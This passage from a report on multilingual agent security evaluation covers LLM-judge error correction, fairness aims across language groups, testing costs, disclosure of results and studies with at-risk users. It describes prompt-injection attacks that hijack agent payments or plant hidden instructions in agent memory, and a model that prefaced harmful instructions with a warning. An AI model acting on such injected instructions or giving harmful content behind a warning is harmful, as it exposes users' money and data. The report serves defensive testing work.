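The detection rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successful, and the false alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successful. Suppose attacks really succeed 40% of the time in both English and Telugu.

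| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 70% |
| False alarms | 5% | 10% |
| **Reported rate** | **41%** | **34%** |
| Judge disagrees with people | 5% | 18% |

Telugu appears 7 points safer even though the true rates are equal. The same judge's errors could also hide a real gap. If the measured rate were 41% in both languages, the true rate would be 40% in English but about 52% in Telugu.

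The invented disagreement rates are close to real ones. In the February exercise, the judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages, including English. The summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes emphasises errors in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. But Japanese had the highest rate and Kiswahili was among the four lowest, so testers have to check the judge in every language.

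The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, a model mentioned legal issues but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human graders rejected it.

Testers can correct for these errors if people grade a sample in each language. Rearranging the formula gives:

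**true rate = (reported rate − false alarms) / (detection − false alarms)**

For Telugu, the corrected rate is (34% − 10%) / (70% − 10%), or 40%. But the correction widens the margin of error. With 156 tasks, the margin is ±8.6 points in English and ±12.4 in Telugu. Both would be wider in practice, because the detection and false-alarm rates are estimates too. For instance, if people had graded 100 successful attacks in Telugu, the detection rate would have a margin of ±9 points.

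More precise questions would prevent some of these errors. Baek and colleagues gave their judge 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task, such as whether any email contained an access key. The judge and human reviewers still sometimes interpreted results differently.

### Averages and the worst-off group

An average over all users is useful for estimating the total number of victims, but a developer can improve it without helping the people at most risk. In this invented example, the developer can afford one of two improvements:

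| Group | Share of users | Attack success now | If the developer helps C | If the developer helps A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| B | 25% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 12% | 40% |
| **Weighted average** | | **12.0%** | **10.6%** | **10.6%** |
| **Worst-off group** | | **40%** | **12%** | **40%** |

Reducing the rate for group C by 28 points improves the average as much as reducing it for group A by 2 points. A developer that reports only the average has no reason to prefer the first improvement, and the second is probably easier.

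The average also depends on how the groups are weighted. Weighting by current users leaves out people who can't yet afford an agent. Suppose group C makes up 5% of users but 30% of the population, and group A makes up 45%. Weighting by population raises the current average from 12.0% to 19.5%. A developer could reasonably publish both averages, because the first describes the harm now and the second gives an idea of the harm if everyone had an agent.

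When testers compare many groups, the worst result tends to overstate that group's risk. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time in each of 20 languages, and a tester runs 156 tasks per language. By chance alone, the highest measured rate will be about 47% on average. With 1,530 tasks per language, it will be about 42%. Testers should therefore run new tasks in the language that looks worst before reporting that its speakers are less safe.

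### What would count as fair

People could disagree about what developers should aim for even if measurements were perfect. The simplest aim is **equal attack success**, where the same attack works equally often against everyone's agent. Developers can measure this in a laboratory and have a lot of control over it, but they could also achieve it by making the safer groups less safe. For example, Grok did better in Bengali than in English, so weakening its refusals in Bengali would close the gap between the two languages without helping anyone.

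Equal attack success rates also wouldn't make expected losses equal. If a journalist's agent receives ten times as many attack attempts as an office worker's, and each successful attack causes the same loss, her expected loss is ten times as large.

**Equal expected loss** would require attacks on the journalist's agent to succeed only a tenth as often. This aim comes closer to what people care about, but nobody has good data on how many attempts each group receives. It can also favour the rich. If a thief would take $5,000 from one person and $200 from another, equal losses in dollars would require attacks on the richer person's agent to succeed only 1/25 as often. Measuring losses as a share of income would avoid this, but would miss harms such as the exposure of a journalist's source.

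A **minimum standard** would require every supported language and channel to reach a certain level of security. For example, a specified set of attacks might have to succeed less than 2% of the time in each. Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) similarly propose measurable thresholds for language support in *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, an article from the UN Development Programme and South Korea's AI safety institute.

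Checking that an agent meets a minimum standard can also take much less testing than checking that it is equally secure across languages. Detecting a small gap between two languages can take thousands of tasks, but if none of 149 independent attacks succeeds, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 2%. Allowing no successes is strict, since an agent with a true rate of 1% would fail 78% of the time. A fairer check would use more attacks and allow a few successes.

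The main weakness of a minimum standard is that it permits large relative gaps. With a 2% limit, one group could have a rate of 0.1% and another 1.9%. The standard would also have to specify the attacker's skill and number of attempts. Otherwise, an agent could pass against attacks copied from the web but fail badly against the rewritten attacks that Chen and colleagues used.

A minimum standard still seems the best way to decide whether to release an agent, because it protects the worst-off group and gives developers no reason to make anyone less safe. Publishing the rate for each group would show the remaining gaps. Rough estimates of expected loss could help developers decide which groups, such as journalists, need extra protection.

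### The cost of testing more languages

Such an evaluation might be too expensive, especially for small developers. If a native speaker needs 15 minutes to write or check each task, preparing 1,530 tasks would take about 380 hours per language. Twenty languages would take 7,650 hours, or a little over four years of full-time work for one person. A large AI developer could easily afford that, and it could reuse most of the tasks for later models.

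The number of combinations is a bigger problem. Testing 20 languages on five channels and three versions of a product would mean 300 combinations and 459,000 runs. At an assumed $0.50 a run, that would cost about $230,000, not counting repeated runs or human grading. Testing in some languages would cost more, since Song and colleagues report that using AI in low-resource languages can be up to five times as expensive as in English.

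Testers can save money by first running 150 tasks in every language, then running the full set only where the results look bad or where many people use the agent. This would miss some moderate gaps but should catch the worst ones. Small developers could share tasks, as the governments did when they published the test sets from the February exercise. Some tasks would have to stay private, because developers can train their models on public ones.

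Song and colleagues say that most low-resource languages still can't be systematically tested for safety, because models don't understand them well enough for the tests to work. They suggest working in stages, from recognising the script to following instructions and eventually to full safety monitoring. Until then, a developer could tell users clearly, in their own language, that its agent isn't ready to handle payments in that language.

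### Would the results help attackers?

Publishing that attacks often succeed in Amharic could help criminals choose their methods or targets. How much it would help depends on whether the attack or the user's request has to be in Amharic. If the attack has to be, a criminal could use it against anyone's agent, but could probably have discovered this with a translation tool and a few hours of trial and error. If the user's request has to be, the report would identify Amharic speakers as easy targets. This is more worrying because it could lead to more attacks on people who already have weak protection.

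But developers already publish information about their systems' weaknesses. Anthropic's card reports which models and settings are easiest to attack, and that successful attacks in one test came through an older model. Information about the languages in which agents are easiest to attack is no more sensitive in principle. Keeping it secret would also leave users, banks and charities unable to take precautions, and would reduce the pressure on developers to fix the problem.

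Testers could reduce the danger of publishing their results by telling the developer first and waiting a fixed period, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. They could also publish success rates without the attacks that worked. OpenAI does something similar with the safeguards for Dots, publishing a summary and keeping details that could help attackers in an internal report. If a developer hasn't fixed a severe weakness in one language by the deadline, it could stop its agent from making payments in that language until the weakness is fixed.

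### Testing with people at risk

Some questions require human participants, such as whether a blind user notices a hijacked payment or whether a survivor of partner abuse finds a hidden instruction in her agent's memory. An experiment could frighten these people, expose their data or alert an abuser. Having a researcher stand in for them, as Mader and colleagues did with Lockdown Mode, avoids these risks but can't answer these questions.

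Several precautions would allow more realistic studies. Participants could use a spare phone and an account with invented messages and money, so that no attack could reach their real data. Researchers could tell them beforehand that the agent might be attacked and let them stop at any time. This warning would make people more alert than usual, so the study would probably underestimate how many attacks they miss in daily life. Researchers could estimate this effect by testing people who aren't at particular risk with and without the warning.

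People from at-risk groups could help as paid experts instead of targets. A support worker who has helped hundreds of abuse survivors could describe how an abuser might use an agent, and testers could then try those methods on their own accounts. A journalist could write the kind of message she would expect from a real source.

Small samples limit what such studies can show. If none of 20 participants misses an attack, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Detailed results about a small group can also identify its members. A report that one of three exiled journalists from a particular country lost control of her agent might let that country's government identify her. Researchers should therefore combine small groups before publishing, even though this hides some differences between them.
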